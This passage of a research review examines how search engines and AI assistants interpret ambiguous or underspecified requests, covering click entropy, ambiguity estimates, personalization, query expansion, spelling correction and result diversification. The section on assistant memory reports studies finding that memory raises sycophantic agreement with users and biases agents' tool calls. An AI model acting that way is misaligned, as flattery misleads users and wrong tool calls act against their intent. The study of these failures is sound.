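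The strongest evidence for model judges comes from the search engine Bing. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and human labellers on about 2.5 million pairs of results that real searchers had rated. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, compared with 24% for Microsoft employees and 19% for the best crowd workers.

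*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 computer science researchers as they used a tool that writes personalized literature reports. The researchers brought their own questions and judged the tool's profile of them, the steps it proposed and the finished reports. Four model judges then tried to predict whether each researcher had liked each output. Even with the same material the researcher had seen and six worked examples, none of them did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer.

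The judges missed problems that mattered to the users. In an earlier test with made-up users, a model judge preferred the personalized steps to generic ones more than 90% of the time. When real people rejected a proposed step, it was often because the step would narrow the report too much (44% of cases) or stray from what they wanted (24%).

The tasks differed, which probably explains much of the contrast. The individual matters less in judging whether a web page suits a query than in judging whether a proposed step suits someone's research. Bing's engineers had also chosen their instructions to GPT-4 by checking its labels against those of real searchers. Balepur and colleagues used off-the-shelf judges, and they accept that a different prompt or model might do better. A judge that works for one kind of request may therefore not work for another, so developers have to check it against the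 people who made the requests.

### Do longer prompts close the gap?

A prompt to an assistant is often much longer than a search query, so it should give an outsider more information. The extra length helps most in identifying what the person stated. For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people and a language model each listed the intent and details stated in 50 complete, detailed requests. The model agreed with each person at a kappa above 0.8, only slightly below the agreement between the two people. But they were listing only what the text contained, and none of the people who wrote the requests checked the lists for things they had wanted but not mentioned. The researchers had also chosen the requests for completeness, and only 5% of the prompts they started with passed all their filters.

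Thomas and colleagues came closer to a direct test in a separate experiment. They had GPT-4 judge documents for 250 search topics and compared its labels with those of the people who had written the topics. Some prompts contained only a short query, such as "hubble telescope achievements". Others also included the topic writer's explanation, which excluded, for example, articles only about the telescope's faults and repairs. Adding a one-sentence description raised agreement, measured by kappa, by 0.01, and adding the fuller explanation raised it by 0.06. Telling the model to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised it by 0.21.

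The explanations might have helped more if the queries had been vaguer. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 already had enough information about these public topics to infer most of what the explanations added. It would have less information about someone's unfinished report or the contents of their folders.

Length is also a poor guide to how clearly a person expressed their intent. Sappelli and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of words in a query and how specific the searcher's goal was. More than half of the most specific queries had one or two words. In Ruthven's study, the longest forum posts tended to come from people who had not managed to say what they needed.

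Extra detail can only help an outsider with things the writer thought to mention. Someone could write three paragraphs about which old reports to delete, covering dates, subfolders and file types, without saying to keep the 2018 template, because they had forgotten it was there. Two raters reading those paragraphs would probably agree that the agent should delete the template.

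## How often do the same words mean different things?

Someone who knows nothing about a user can still guess well what they want if nearly everyone who uses the same words wants the same thing. Researchers have tried to measure how often that is true, mostly by looking queries up in dictionaries or studying what searchers click. Their answers depend a good deal on what they count as a different meaning.

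### Double meanings and open aspects

*Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015), a survey of ways to mix search results, compares three queries. "Bond" is ambiguous, because it could mean a debt certificate, a string quartet or the secret agent. "James Bond" is faceted, meaning that its subject is clear but the person might want any of several aspects of it, such as the books, the films or the games. The survey counts "James Bond books" as clear, though the person might still want either to buy one or to learn what order to read them in.

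A faceted request can be specific enough to answer, even though many researchers call faceted queries underspecified. A page that introduces James Bond and links to the books and films would suit most people who typed his name, but no page about him would help someone who wanted to invest in bonds.

*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines a query as ambiguous only if some of its valid answers can't be true together under a single reading. "Capital of Georgia" is ambiguous, because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "Rivers in France" has many correct answers, but they don't conflict.

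The paper also looked for ambiguity that shows in the wording, such as garbled grammar or a reference to something the query never names. Simple rules picked out about 124,000 candidates from a public collection of 10.4 million search queries, and a review of 6,336 of them confirmed 1,511 as ambiguous. If the other candidates would be confirmed at the same rate, about 0.3% of the collection is ambiguous in this way. Rules of this kind would miss "capital of Georgia" because nothing is wrong with its wording. Researchers need either knowledge of the world or a record of what people did after they searched to find such queries.

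### Click entropy

Search engines keep such a record. If everyone who types a query clicks the same page, they probably want the same thing. Click entropy measures how widely the clicks for one query spread over different results:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of clicks that went to page *i*, and entropy is measured in bits. If searchers for "jaguar" click four pages equally often, each page has a share of 1/4, whose base-2 logarithm is −2. Each page then contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, for a total of 2 bits. If 90% of clicks go to a car maker's site and 10% to a page about the animal, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. If every click goes to one page, the entropy is zero.

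Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular pages that would produce the same spread. That is four pages for 2 bits, about 1.4 for 0.47 bits and eight for 3 bits.

Click entropy measures how clicks are spread across pages, which can differ from how many meanings a query has. A query scores 2 bits if everyone opens the same four hotel sites to compare prices, and also if searchers split evenly among four meanings of "jaguar" and each group clicks a different page. *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* (Teevan, Dumais and Liebling, 2008) found that queries with more varied behaviour also tended to have more varied judgments of relevance, but that behaviour also depended on other things, including the task and the quality of the results. Click entropy can also understate the variety of meanings, because people habitually click the top result.

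### One month of searches

In *Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity*, Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2009) studied 14.9 million log entries from one month of 2006 on Microsoft Live Search, the forerunner of Bing, to find out how many queries might benefit from a mix of results. They calculated click entropy for 14,909 distinct queries that people had each typed at least 50 times.

About 18% of these queries had an entropy above 3 bits, which the researchers treated as high. Almost all of those were searches for information. More than 90% of the low-entropy queries were web addresses or organization names, so click entropy largely separated Broder's navigational queries from the rest.

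Clough and colleagues also looked for people who, within a minute, typed a second query that shared a word with the first, a sign that the first results may have missed something. Counting queries that showed either sign, they estimated that 9.5% to 16.2% of queries could benefit from varied results. The estimate rose as they lowered the minimum number of times a query or rewording had to occur to be counted. Only 0.6% to 2.4% of queries showed both signs, so using either one alone would have given a much lower total.

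The researchers describe their range as a lower bound. It may be too low for rare queries, because clicks provide little evidence about them. But their definition of a rewording also includes someone who types "hotels in pariss" and corrects the spelling ten seconds later. Counting people like this, who didn't need varied results, could make the range too high.

Clough and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of meanings a query has and its click entropy, which measures how scattered users' clicks are. They tested queries that exactly matched an ambiguous term in WordNet, a dictionary database, or in Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. The correlation was −0.02 for 1,592 WordNet terms and 0.07 for 2,452 Wikipedia terms. Even the higher figure accounts for only half a percent of the variation in click entropy, which suggests that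 double meanings are not the main reason for scattered clicks.

The researchers also checked some of the field's favourite examples of ambiguity. "Bank" had an entropy of 1.68 bits, "jaguar" 2.73 and "java" 3.73, equivalent to about three, seven and thirteen equally popular pages. They called all three low, although "java" was above their own threshold for high entropy.

The length of a term's Wikipedia article predicted the spread of clicks better, with a correlation of 0.23 among 1,202 terms that had one dominant meaning. Longer articles tend to cover broader subjects, so this fits the idea that clicks spread more when a query leaves open which aspect of a subject the user wants than when its words have two meanings. But the correlation is weak, and the clicks depend on which results the search engine showed. If the first page for "jaguar" showed only cars, someone who wanted the animal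 had no relevant result there to click.

### Three estimates near 16%

Song, Luo and colleagues (2007), in *Identifying Ambiguous Queries in Web Search*, asked people to sort queries by how ambiguous they were and trained a program on the labels. The program classified 87% of labelled queries correctly, and they used it to estimate that about 16% of queries in a real log were ambiguous. The journal version, *Identification of Ambiguous Queries in Web Search* (2009), gives the same figures. The 16% is a rough estimate because the program's 13% error rate is nearly as large.

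In *Ambiguous queries*, Sanderson (2008) looked for queries in a 2006 log that exactly matched an ambiguous entry in WordNet or Wikipedia. He found many, including some of more than one word. The matching terms averaged 2.96 meanings in WordNet and 7.39 in Wikipedia. According to Santos and colleagues, over 16% of the queries Sanderson sampled were ambiguous.

Santos and colleagues conclude that these two studies and the one by Clough and colleagues agree on about 16%. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the studies measured different things. Sanderson counted words that *can* have several meanings, Song and colleagues counted queries that look ambiguous to a reader, and Clough and colleagues counted queries after which people behaved as if they wanted variety. Clough's team, which included Sanderson, found that dictionary meanings hardly predicted that behaviour.

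Sanderson's figure also changes with the set of queries. *Inducing Word Senses to Improve Web Search Result Clustering* (Navigli and Crisafulli, 2010) reports his result as around 3% of web queries and 23% of the most frequent ones. Short, popular queries are more likely to match a dictionary entry exactly. The figure also depends on whether researchers count searches or distinct queries. If 20 out of 100 searches are for "jaguar" and the other 80 are all different and clear, 20% of the searches are ambiguous but only 1 of the 81 distinct queries is.

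Exact matching counts some queries as ambiguous when it shouldn't and misses others. It would count "amazon", though most people who type it probably want the shop rather than the river. It would miss "beagle search", which Navigli and Crisafulli cite as ambiguous because it could refer to dogs, a Linux search tool or a spacecraft. Reference works also omit many of the meanings that web pages use. When people compared the top 100 Yahoo results for each of 158 ambiguous queries with the meanings listed in Wikipedia, only about half of the results fitted any of them.

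Counts for full questions vary even more. Crowd workers for *AmbigQA* (2020) searched Wikipedia for answers to questions that people had typed into Google, and marked 47% of one large set as ambiguous. They usually ran several searches and read several pages for each question, so many of the ambiguities may not have been obvious at the start. Someone who asks when a film came out may not know that it had a festival premiere in May and a general release in October. Only 23% of the ambiguous questions were ambiguous because they could refer to more than one person, place or thing, according to *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025).

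*A²Search* (2025) found valid alternative answers for only 12.7% of questions from the same Google collection, and for 7.0% to 19.7% across seven collections. It counted an alternative only if a language model produced it while trying to answer the question and could support it with evidence. The workers had been looking for second readings, which probably explains why they found so many more.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
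|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Queries a program classed as ambiguous after learning from people's labels | About 16% |
| Sanderson | Queries that exactly matched an ambiguous dictionary or encyclopedia entry | 3%, over 16% or 23%, depending on the report and the queries |
| Clough and colleagues | Queries with scattered clicks or quick rewordings | 9.5–16.2% |
| *AmbigQA* | Questions that workers marked as ambiguous after searching | 47% |
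| *A²Search* | Questions for which models found another supported answer | 7.0–19.7% |

A developer can't work out from these figures alone how often an assistant would fail by choosing one reading and acting on it. That also depends on how many people want each reading and how much they would mind getting the wrong one.

### When people seem to want the same thing

People can want different results even from a query with only one meaning. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009), in *Potential for Personalization*, asked Microsoft employees to rate about 40 search results for each of several queries. The employees either repeated a search from earlier that day or picked a query that interested them from a list. They judged whether they personally would want each result, and they saw the results in random order so that the search engine's ranking wouldn't sway them. This produced 699 sets of ratings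 for 119 queries.

Some people plainly meant different things by the same query. One person who chose "cancer" wanted information about treatments, and another wanted the astrological sign. But three people who chose "Microsoft" said in almost identical terms that they wanted information about the company, and they still rated the results differently. Of the 40 results, 26 were considered relevant by at least one of the three, but at least two people gave the same rating to only six of those 26. All three agreed on only one page, the company's home page.

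The descriptions were too vague to reveal the differences. People often just put "information about" in front of the query. "Information about UW", for example, could still mean the University of Washington or the University of Wisconsin. One participant explained that "trailblazer" meant the Chevrolet car, but not whether they wanted its price or its safety ratings.

Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a person who rates 40 results might rate a few differently the next day. The participants also worked for Microsoft and may have had unusually varied reasons to look up their own employer. Still, it is risky to assume that two people want the same answer just because an outsider would summarize their goals the same way.

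### One list for two people

A search engine that gives everyone the same list has to compromise between people who want different results. To measure how much people lose this way, Teevan and colleagues scored each list by adding up a person's ratings, with 2 for a highly relevant result, 1 for a relevant one and 0 for the rest. They divided each rating after the first by the logarithm of its position, so results lower down counted for less. They then divided the total by the highest total possible for that person, so a perfect order scores 1.

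For example, two users judged ten results for the query "slr digital camera". User A found four of them relevant. User B found an encyclopedia article on this type of camera highly relevant and two other results relevant. B's ideal list starts with those three. With base-2 logarithms, its score is 2 + 1/1 + 1/1.58 = 3.63.

The best list for A and B together also begins with the encyclopedia article, followed by a guide they both liked. Canon's page, which only A wanted, comes third, and B's remaining result drops to fourth. B's total is now 2 + 1/1 + 0 + 1/2 = 3.50. B's score is therefore 3.50/3.63 = 0.96 and A's is 0.97, whereas each would have scored 1.00 with their own list.

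The loss is small because A and B partly agree and because the shared list is the best possible. The search engine's actual order scores only 0.52 for A and 0.23 for B in the paper. (Applying the same formula to the ratings printed for those ten results gives about 0.88 and 0.65, so the published scores may be based on a longer list.) On either set of figures, most of the improvement for these two people would come from a better shared list, and separate lists would add only a few hundredths.

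The gap between the best shared list and the best list for each person widens as more people share the list, though it seems to level off for larger groups. Teevan and colleagues call this gap the potential for personalization, the most a system could gain by knowing exactly what each person wanted. The gap was smaller when they used clicks instead of ratings, probably because people click the top results regardless of what they want. Studies based on click entropy may therefore understate how much people differ.

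### What personal history added

The researchers then tried to close some of the gap with a system that used the text of documents, emails and web pages on a person's computer, along with the sites that person had visited. When someone who worked on information retrieval searched for "SIGIR", the system could rank the research conference above the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction, which has the same initials.

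On the 699 sets of ratings, the ordinary web ranking scored 0.57. Ranking only by visited sites scored 0.53, and only by the person's documents 0.47, so neither could replace the ranking based on other people's data. A combination of all three scored 0.59, a statistically significant but small improvement. The combined system left the first few results mostly unchanged.

In a five-week trial, 170 employees saw three extra results above the normal ones. They clicked on these extra results for 5.5% of queries when the results were personalized and 4.3% when they were the top three web results. With personalization, the rate was 7.5% when more than 100 items in the person's history matched the query, but 4.2% when one to five did, so a little history seemed to add nothing.

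Even this comparison may overstate how well the system works. The researchers showed ordinary results for a random 5% of queries, but also for another 31% because the person's history had too little to do with the query. People may be more likely to click when they search for something familiar.

### From queries to prompts

These studies suggest that an assistant will often be right if it takes the most common reading of an ambiguous request. The low click entropy of "bank" supports this, as does *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), which found that clarifying questions were more useful for faceted queries than for ambiguous ones and suggests that one intent usually dominates an ambiguous query. But even if the common reading is right nine times out of ten, the errors are uneven, since an astrologer who asks about Cancer will want the less common meaning every time. A language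 model may also make the popular reading look more dominant than it is. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* found that text added to a query by a language model often helped less when the query was highly ambiguous, and hypothesizes that such text mainly covers the most popular reading.

Missing details are probably a bigger problem for assistants than words with double meanings. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used a deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a report with citations. They picked out 203 conversations in which the user reworded the request after seeing an answer, and compared the first version with the last.

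In 176 of the 203, the last version added information missing from the first. Of these, 45% limited the scope, for example to a period or a population, 37% added a precise technical term, and 33% added preferences about the answer, such as what to compare. Some did more than one. None of these categories is itself a double meaning, though a missing technical term can leave a vague word open to several readings.

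You can't conclude that 87% of prompts are underspecified, because Wen and colleagues left out conversations in which the person never reworded the request. Three people is also a very small sample, and some of them may have thought of the new detail only after reading the first answer, as Taylor's student did with the Philco amplifier. The study is better evidence of what kinds of detail people leave out than of how often they do.

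### Memory in assistants

Many assistants now store facts from earlier conversations and add the ones that seem relevant to a new request, much as the Microsoft system drew on a person's files. These facts can fill in some missing details, but recent tests show that they can also distort the answer.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that language models widely over-personalize, applying stored preferences where they don't belong and so departing from what the user meant. One reason, according to *Beyond Similarity* (2026), is that a memory can be close to a request in subject and still be the wrong one to use. Suppose a user has told an assistant that they are vegetarian and now asks for a dinner menu for their father's birthday. The assistant will probably retrieve that memory because it is about food, but whether it applies depends on who will be eating.

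Much of the research concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In the tests for *Beyond Similarity*, the rate of sycophantic failures averaged 19.3% without memory and rose to about 37.5–44.9% with it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with simply giving the model the earlier conversation, using made-up users who held a misconception. The memory systems made sycophancy worse, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. One proposed remedy is to include the assistant's side of the conversation in the memory, which makes sense if the extraction would otherwise keep the user's mistaken belief and lose the correction.

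*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building the profiles.

These results are limited evidence about interpretation, because an assistant can understand a question perfectly and still give a flattering answer. *PersistBench* (2026) defines the problem using questions whose answers should not depend on the user's beliefs, and *OP-Bench* (2026) uses questions written to invite agreement. Tests like these show that memory can do harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use or how often it helps.

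*Beyond Similarity* also found that memory increased the rate of faulty tool calls (the commands an agent uses to act) by biasing the details the agent filled in. For example, an agent that remembers someone's usual airport might book a flight from there while the person is away on a long trip. The Microsoft system's mistakes were easier to ignore because it showed personalized results in a separate box above the ordinary ones. An assistant usually gives one answer, and the person can't see what it would have been without the memory.

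Memory seems most useful when it records what the person meant by similar words before. If someone said in March that "old" reports are the ones a newer version has replaced, the agent has good reason to keep the final 2019 report the next time they ask it to delete the old ones. A memory that the person likes tidy folders is also about files, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether "old" means replaced or just written long ago, and it might encourage it to delete too much.

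## When should a system depart from the words it was given?

An agent that interprets "old" by remembering what the person meant by it in March is relying on more than the words of the request. Search systems have departed from people's words for decades by choosing one meaning for an ambiguous word, adding related words to a query, or correcting its spelling. Any of these changes can bring the results closer to what the person wanted or further from it.

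### Choosing a meaning for a word

By the early 1990s, one large trial had found that search results got worse when a program first worked out the meaning of each word, and another had found no significant difference. The step had seemed likely to help, since it could keep articles about cricket bats out of the results for someone interested in the animal. It was hard to tell why it hadn't, because nobody had reliable figures on how often the programs chose the right meaning. In *Word Sense Disambiguation and Information Retrieval* (1994), Sanderson created the ambiguity artificially, so that he knew the right meaning of every word and could set the error rate himself.

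He used 22,173 Reuters news stories that people had labelled with subject codes, such as "crude" for stories about oil, and divided them at random into two halves. For each subject, a program took the stories with that code in the first half, picked out words that set them apart, and searched the second half for those words. A result counted as relevant if it had the same code. He scored the results with the F-measure, which combines precision (p) and recall (r):

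F = 2pr / (p + r)

Precision of 0.4 and recall of 0.5, for example, give an F of 0.44.

Sanderson then merged words at random and ran the same searches again. For example, he might replace every "banana" and "kalashnikov" with the artificial word "banana/kalashnikov". He did this with groups of two, three, four, five and ten words. Groups of ten reduced the collection's roughly 40,000 distinct words to about 4,000.

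Merging words in pairs made little difference to the results, and even groups of ten caused only a fairly small drop. The main exception was queries of one or two words. In a longer query, the words help settle each other's meaning, since a story that contains "vampire", "flying", "mammal" and "bat" is unlikely to be about sport. But Sanderson mentions users of a news service who typed only "major" to find stories about John Major, then the British prime minister, and also got stories about army majors and major events.

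In a second experiment, he merged words in groups of five and then separated them again with a controlled share of errors. For each error, the program put back a random wrong word from the group. When the program was right 75% of the time, the searches did worse than if he had left the words merged. At 90%, they did about as well as with merged words, and slightly better for one- and two-word queries.

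The likely reason is that a wrong guess harms a search in a different way than ambiguity does. Suppose a story about banana exports contains the merged word. A search for "banana exports" can still find it, and "exports" helps it rank above most stories about rifles. If the program wrongly restores the word as "kalashnikov", the search loses that match, and the story starts to appear in searches for rifles.

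### How far the artificial words can be trusted

The artificial words merged unrelated terms, such as those for bananas and rifles, whereas the meanings of a real word are often related. Sanderson (1996), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Word sense disambiguation and information retrieval*, acknowledges this difference but doubts that it affected the results much. He found that when five words were merged, the most common one accounted for 78% of occurrences on average. Among real words with five meanings, the most common meaning accounted for 72%, so the artificial words were realistic in this respect. This imbalance also helps explain why merging did so little harm, because most merged words still meant the same thing most of the time.

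Sanderson repeated the experiment on two older test collections with queries that people had written, and put the break-even point at about 80% accuracy instead of 90%. On one collection, CACM, it seems to have been lower still. F was 0.28 with the words merged, 0.30 when the program restored 80% of them correctly, and 0.28 when it restored 70%. Sanderson thought the difference came from the queries. A program had chosen the Reuters query words because they picked out relevant stories well, while people's own queries may contain only a few such words.

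It also matters which words the program gets wrong. Sanderson spread the errors at random. A program that instead always chose the most common word in each group of five would be right about 78% of the time, but the searches would do exactly as well as with the merged words, because the program would only have renamed each merged word.

Real disambiguation has sometimes helped. Sanderson's thesis describes a program by Schütze and Pedersen that improved search by 7–14%. It looked for common uses of a word in the collection itself, such as "ball" in stories about tennis and "ball" in stories about football, instead of using dictionary meanings. It avoided guessing at rare uses by ignoring any that occurred fifty times or fewer. The test queries also gave it plenty of context, since they were often more than 100 words long.

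### Adding words to a query

Someone who searches for "heart attack" may miss an article that uses only the term "myocardial infarction". Query expansion tries to prevent this by adding related terms. In a common automatic version, the system runs the original query, assumes the top results are relevant, picks out words that are unusually common in them, and searches again with those words added. If the top results for "jaguar" are all about cars, it may add "engine" and "dealer", and pages about the animal will fall further down the list.

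The average score can rise despite many such failures. If expansion raises the scores of four queries by 0.20 each and lowers the scores of six others by 0.10 each, the average rises by 0.02, even though most of the people searching are worse off.

*Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization* (Collins-Thompson, 2009) tested query expansion on 700 queries from six collections. The standard method, which added twenty words from the top fifty results to each query, raised average precision (a score that rewards relevant results near the top) by 14.4% on average. On wt10g, a collection of web pages, it raised the score by 5.2% but hurt slightly more queries than it helped. The queries it hurt lost a net total of 59 relevant documents from their top twenty results.

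Collins-Thompson then tried a more cautious method, modeled on how investors balance risky assets against a safe one. It treats the original query as the safe asset and each added word as a risky one. The method gives the original words a high weight, prefers added words that relate to several parts of the query, and adds nothing if the risk looks too high. On wt10g, it roughly halved the loss, to 29 documents, and raised the average improvement to 14.0%. Across the six collections, it almost eliminated cases in which a query lost more than 60% of its average precision.

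Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft wrote in *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion* that any expansion method helps and hurts nearly equal numbers of queries, and that many working search systems avoided expansion because it damaged individual queries. The first claim is too pessimistic for some of Collins-Thompson's collections. On the best of them, the share of queries that the standard method helped exceeded the share it hurt by 48 percentage points.

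Predicting which queries to leave alone has proved difficult. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared the language of the results before and after expansion, and went back to the original results if the two differed too much. They chose the cut-off using the correct answers, which a working system would not have. Even so, on one set of fifty queries the method raised the score only from 0.2715 to 0.2756, while perfect choices would have given 0.3011. On another set it did worse than expanding every query, scoring 0.2212 against 0.2524.

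### Three ways to handle a misspelling

Spelling correction is the most familiar departure from a person's words, and is often very useful. Singh (2026), in *Spelling Correction in Healthcare Query-Answer Systems*, tested it on 103 questions that people had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Each search scored 1 divided by the position of its first relevant result, so it scored 0.5 if that result came second. Correction raised the average score from 0.633 to 0.691. The search method counted only exact word matches, so a misspelled drug name contributed nothing until the program corrected it. Methods that compare meanings would probably gain less.

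A more cautious program reached 0.682. It changed a word by only one letter, and only into a word that occurred at least five times in the medical texts. It kept most of the benefit and risked fewer wrong changes, because it altered 51 queries instead of 71. Singh warns that the less cautious program is more likely to "correct" short medical abbreviations such as "RX".

A search engine that suspects a misspelling can correct it silently, correct it and offer a link back to the original, or search for the original and ask "did you mean". Imagine 100 searches in which it suspects a misspelling and is right about 90 of them:

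| What the search engine does | In the 90 searches where it is right | In the 10 where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects silently | Good results with no effort | Wrong results, perhaps with no sign of why |
| Corrects and offers the original | Good results with no effort | One click to go back |
| Asks "did you mean" | One click to get good results | Good results with no effort |

Correcting a query while offering the original works as well as silent correction when the guess is right and better when it is wrong. If the search engine asks first, the extra click falls to people whose query it guessed correctly instead of those it misread, so asking makes more sense when it is less sure. Google says it asks when it is "pretty sure" and corrects automatically when it is "very confident", but always tells the person and lets them return to their original query.

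The table depends on people noticing and using the link, but often they don't. Hearst's chapter *Query Reformulation* (2009) describes a study in which 37 people made errors while using Google and none clicked the suggested spelling. In other figures from Google, 33% of people who reworded a two-word query used the suggestion, but only 5% did for three-word queries. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default* (2009), Google had said that people ignored the suggestion even when it was in red, and the company began placing two results for the corrected spelling above the ordinary ones.

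Hearst also reports that programs trained on query logs, which include the corrections people made by retyping their queries, were 88–90% accurate on about half of misspellings. A search engine does not have to attempt the other half. If it shows its corrections, 90% accuracy may be acceptable, because people can undo most mistakes with one click.

Changes to a query are harder to correct when the system doesn't disclose them. Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected* describes a search for "oper labs" that Google appeared to treat as "opera labs" without telling the person. The article's writer, Danny Sullivan, did not object to automatic changes if the search engine disclosed them. Yahoo did so in a note at the bottom of the page, which helped one website owner understand why he no longer appeared in its results after an automatic spelling change.

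### Searching for exact words

Some people mean exactly what they type, including the mistakes. A person researching how often people write "carosel" doesn't want pages about carousels. For years, Google let people put a plus sign before a word to search for exactly that word. Anderson (2011), in *Search using your terms, verbatim*, says that people used it in less than half a percent of searches, and that two-thirds of those uses were incorrect. Google removed it, received many requests for a replacement, and added a "verbatim" setting. This turned off spelling correction, synonyms and personalization, and stopped the search engine from treating some words as optional.

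So few people used the plus sign that a literal search would have been a poor default. But people who needed a literal search had trouble getting one without the plus sign, because the search engine could change their next query too.

### When an assistant reads too literally or too freely

An assistant can read the same request too literally or too freely. Suppose someone asks it to fix the typo in the second paragraph of a letter, and "recieve" appears both there and in the heading. Correcting the paragraph without mentioning the heading would be too literal, and rewriting the whole paragraph in a smoother style would be too free. The best response is probably to correct the word in the paragraph and point out the one in the heading, so the person can decide whether to change it, as with a search engine's "did you mean" suggestion.

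Many assistants now have a language model rewrite a question before searching for information, and the rewrite can interpret the question too freely. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, had a small model rewrite 648 finance questions, with instructions to preserve the original intent, improve clarity and add relevant context. In the main test, the rewrites made the results worse for 34.7% of the questions and better for 18.8%.

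Some of the worst rewrites changed what the person had asked. One person asked how "taking over payments" works, a personal finance question in this collection. The model added "in e-commerce platforms", and the relevant document fell out of the top ten. It also narrowed a query about the paper version of the 1099 tax form to one variant, the 1099-NEC. But the 34.7% figure doesn't measure how often the model misread people, because searches also failed for other reasons. In one case, the model replaced "transfer" with "rollover", and the search failed largely because the relevant document used only "transfer".

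The model's rewrites did harm 23.6% of the time when Kotte told it to keep technical terms and add no new constraints, and 42.4% of the time when Kotte told it to expand and clarify freely. For a set of fifty questions about COVID-19, however, rewriting improved the results for thirty and worsened them for sixteen. Early in the pandemic, people used several names for the virus, and replacing "2019-nCOV" with the usual "COVID-19" found more of the relevant papers.

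A model also needs to know something about the subject before it can usefully add to a request. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* tested a method in which the model writes a possible answer and adds it to the query. With word-matching search, this raised the score on a set of web questions by 4 points out of 100 when the model knew the answer and lowered it by about 1 when it didn't. Rewording the question without answering it raised the score less but did no harm in that test. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 3. Current models know much more, though probably not about an employer's internal projects.

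Rewriting a request can still be risky even with better search methods. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting tended to help weaker retrieval models and hurt stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger models already handled the original request well and the rewrite diluted it. A survey, *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that no existing type of query expansion eliminates drift from the original intent.

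*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) contains signs of both errors. It tested systems that run a series of searches to answer one question. When people reworded the questions, accuracy fell, in some cases about as much as it did with spelling errors. This suggests the systems depended too much on the exact wording, although some rewordings were shorter and had lost information. The first few searches stayed very close to the original question, but from the third step the systems began to drift away from it, and the resulting search failures carried through to the final answer.

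These studies test how assistants look things up, so they don't show how often an assistant follows an instruction too literally when its purpose is obvious, or how often an agent edits or buys more than the person asked for, which also depends on its developers' rules. The closest evidence about people's reactions comes from Balepur and colleagues' interviews with computer science researchers, who often rejected a proposed step because it would narrow their report too much.

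### Why 90% is not a threshold for assistants

The 90% break-even point in Sanderson's experiment was the share of words that a program restored correctly across thousands of news stories. It doesn't measure confidence in one reading of one request, so it doesn't imply that an assistant should depart from a request whenever it is at least 90% sure. The break-even point was also 80% or lower on other collections.

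A search engine can return a useful list without settling what an ambiguous word means, but an agent told to delete old reports has to decide which ones count as old. How sure it needs to be depends on what happens if it is wrong. Being 80% sure may be enough if the person can recover the files from a bin, while 99% may be too low if the agent would erase the only copy of the final 2019 report.

Sanderson found that a wrong guess can do more harm than unresolved ambiguity, and that may still apply. Kotte's results on finance questions show a similar imbalance. With the main search model, the original questions scored 0.500. Rewriting all of them lowered the score to 0.448, while choosing perfectly between the original and the rewrite for each question would have raised it only to 0.530.

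Keeping the person's own words can also help a system correct a mistake later. Suppose an agent decides that "old" means created before 2020 and passes the job to a second agent as "delete all reports created before 2020". The second agent finds a 2019 report and has no reason not to delete it. If it had also received the original request, it might have noticed that nothing newer had replaced the report and questioned whether the person wanted it deleted.

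A system has less reason to follow a request literally when hardly anyone could have meant it that way. If someone asks an assistant to email "the whole tema" about Friday's meeting, the assistant should email the team. It can show the list of recipients before sending, in case Tema is a colleague's name.

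## Can one response serve several readings?

A system can sometimes serve several readings of an ambiguous request at once. Search engines can do this by putting pages for different readings on the same list, which is called diversification. Someone who types "flash" might want the Adobe Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a British village called Flash, and a list of ten results has room for all three.

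### Dividing up a list of results

The obvious approach is to give each reading a share of the list that matches its share of users. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, explain why this works badly. If 60% of people want the player, six of the ten results would be about it, but someone who has already found Adobe's official page has little use for five more. They propose choosing the pages that maximize the chance that an average user finds at least one useful result:

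P(S) = Σ P(c) × [1 − Π (1 − V(d, c))]

S is the set of pages shown, P(c) is the share of people who want reading c, and V(d, c) is the chance that page d satisfies someone who wants that reading. Multiplying 1 − V across every page in the set (the Π) gives the chance that all of them fail that person. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one page succeeds. The sum (Σ) adds up these chances across readings, weighting each by the share of people who want it.

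Suppose 60% of users want the player, 30% want Flash Gordon and 10% want the village, and each page satisfies 80% of the users who want its subject and nobody else. Two pages about the player satisfy 96% of the users who want it, because the second page satisfies 80% of the users in that group whom the first one didn't. That is 0.6 × 0.96 = 57.6% of all users. One page on the player and one on Flash Gordon satisfy 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 72%.

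Agrawal and colleagues build the list one page at a time, always adding the page that raises the total most:

| Pages on the player, Flash Gordon and the village | Users satisfied |
|---|---|
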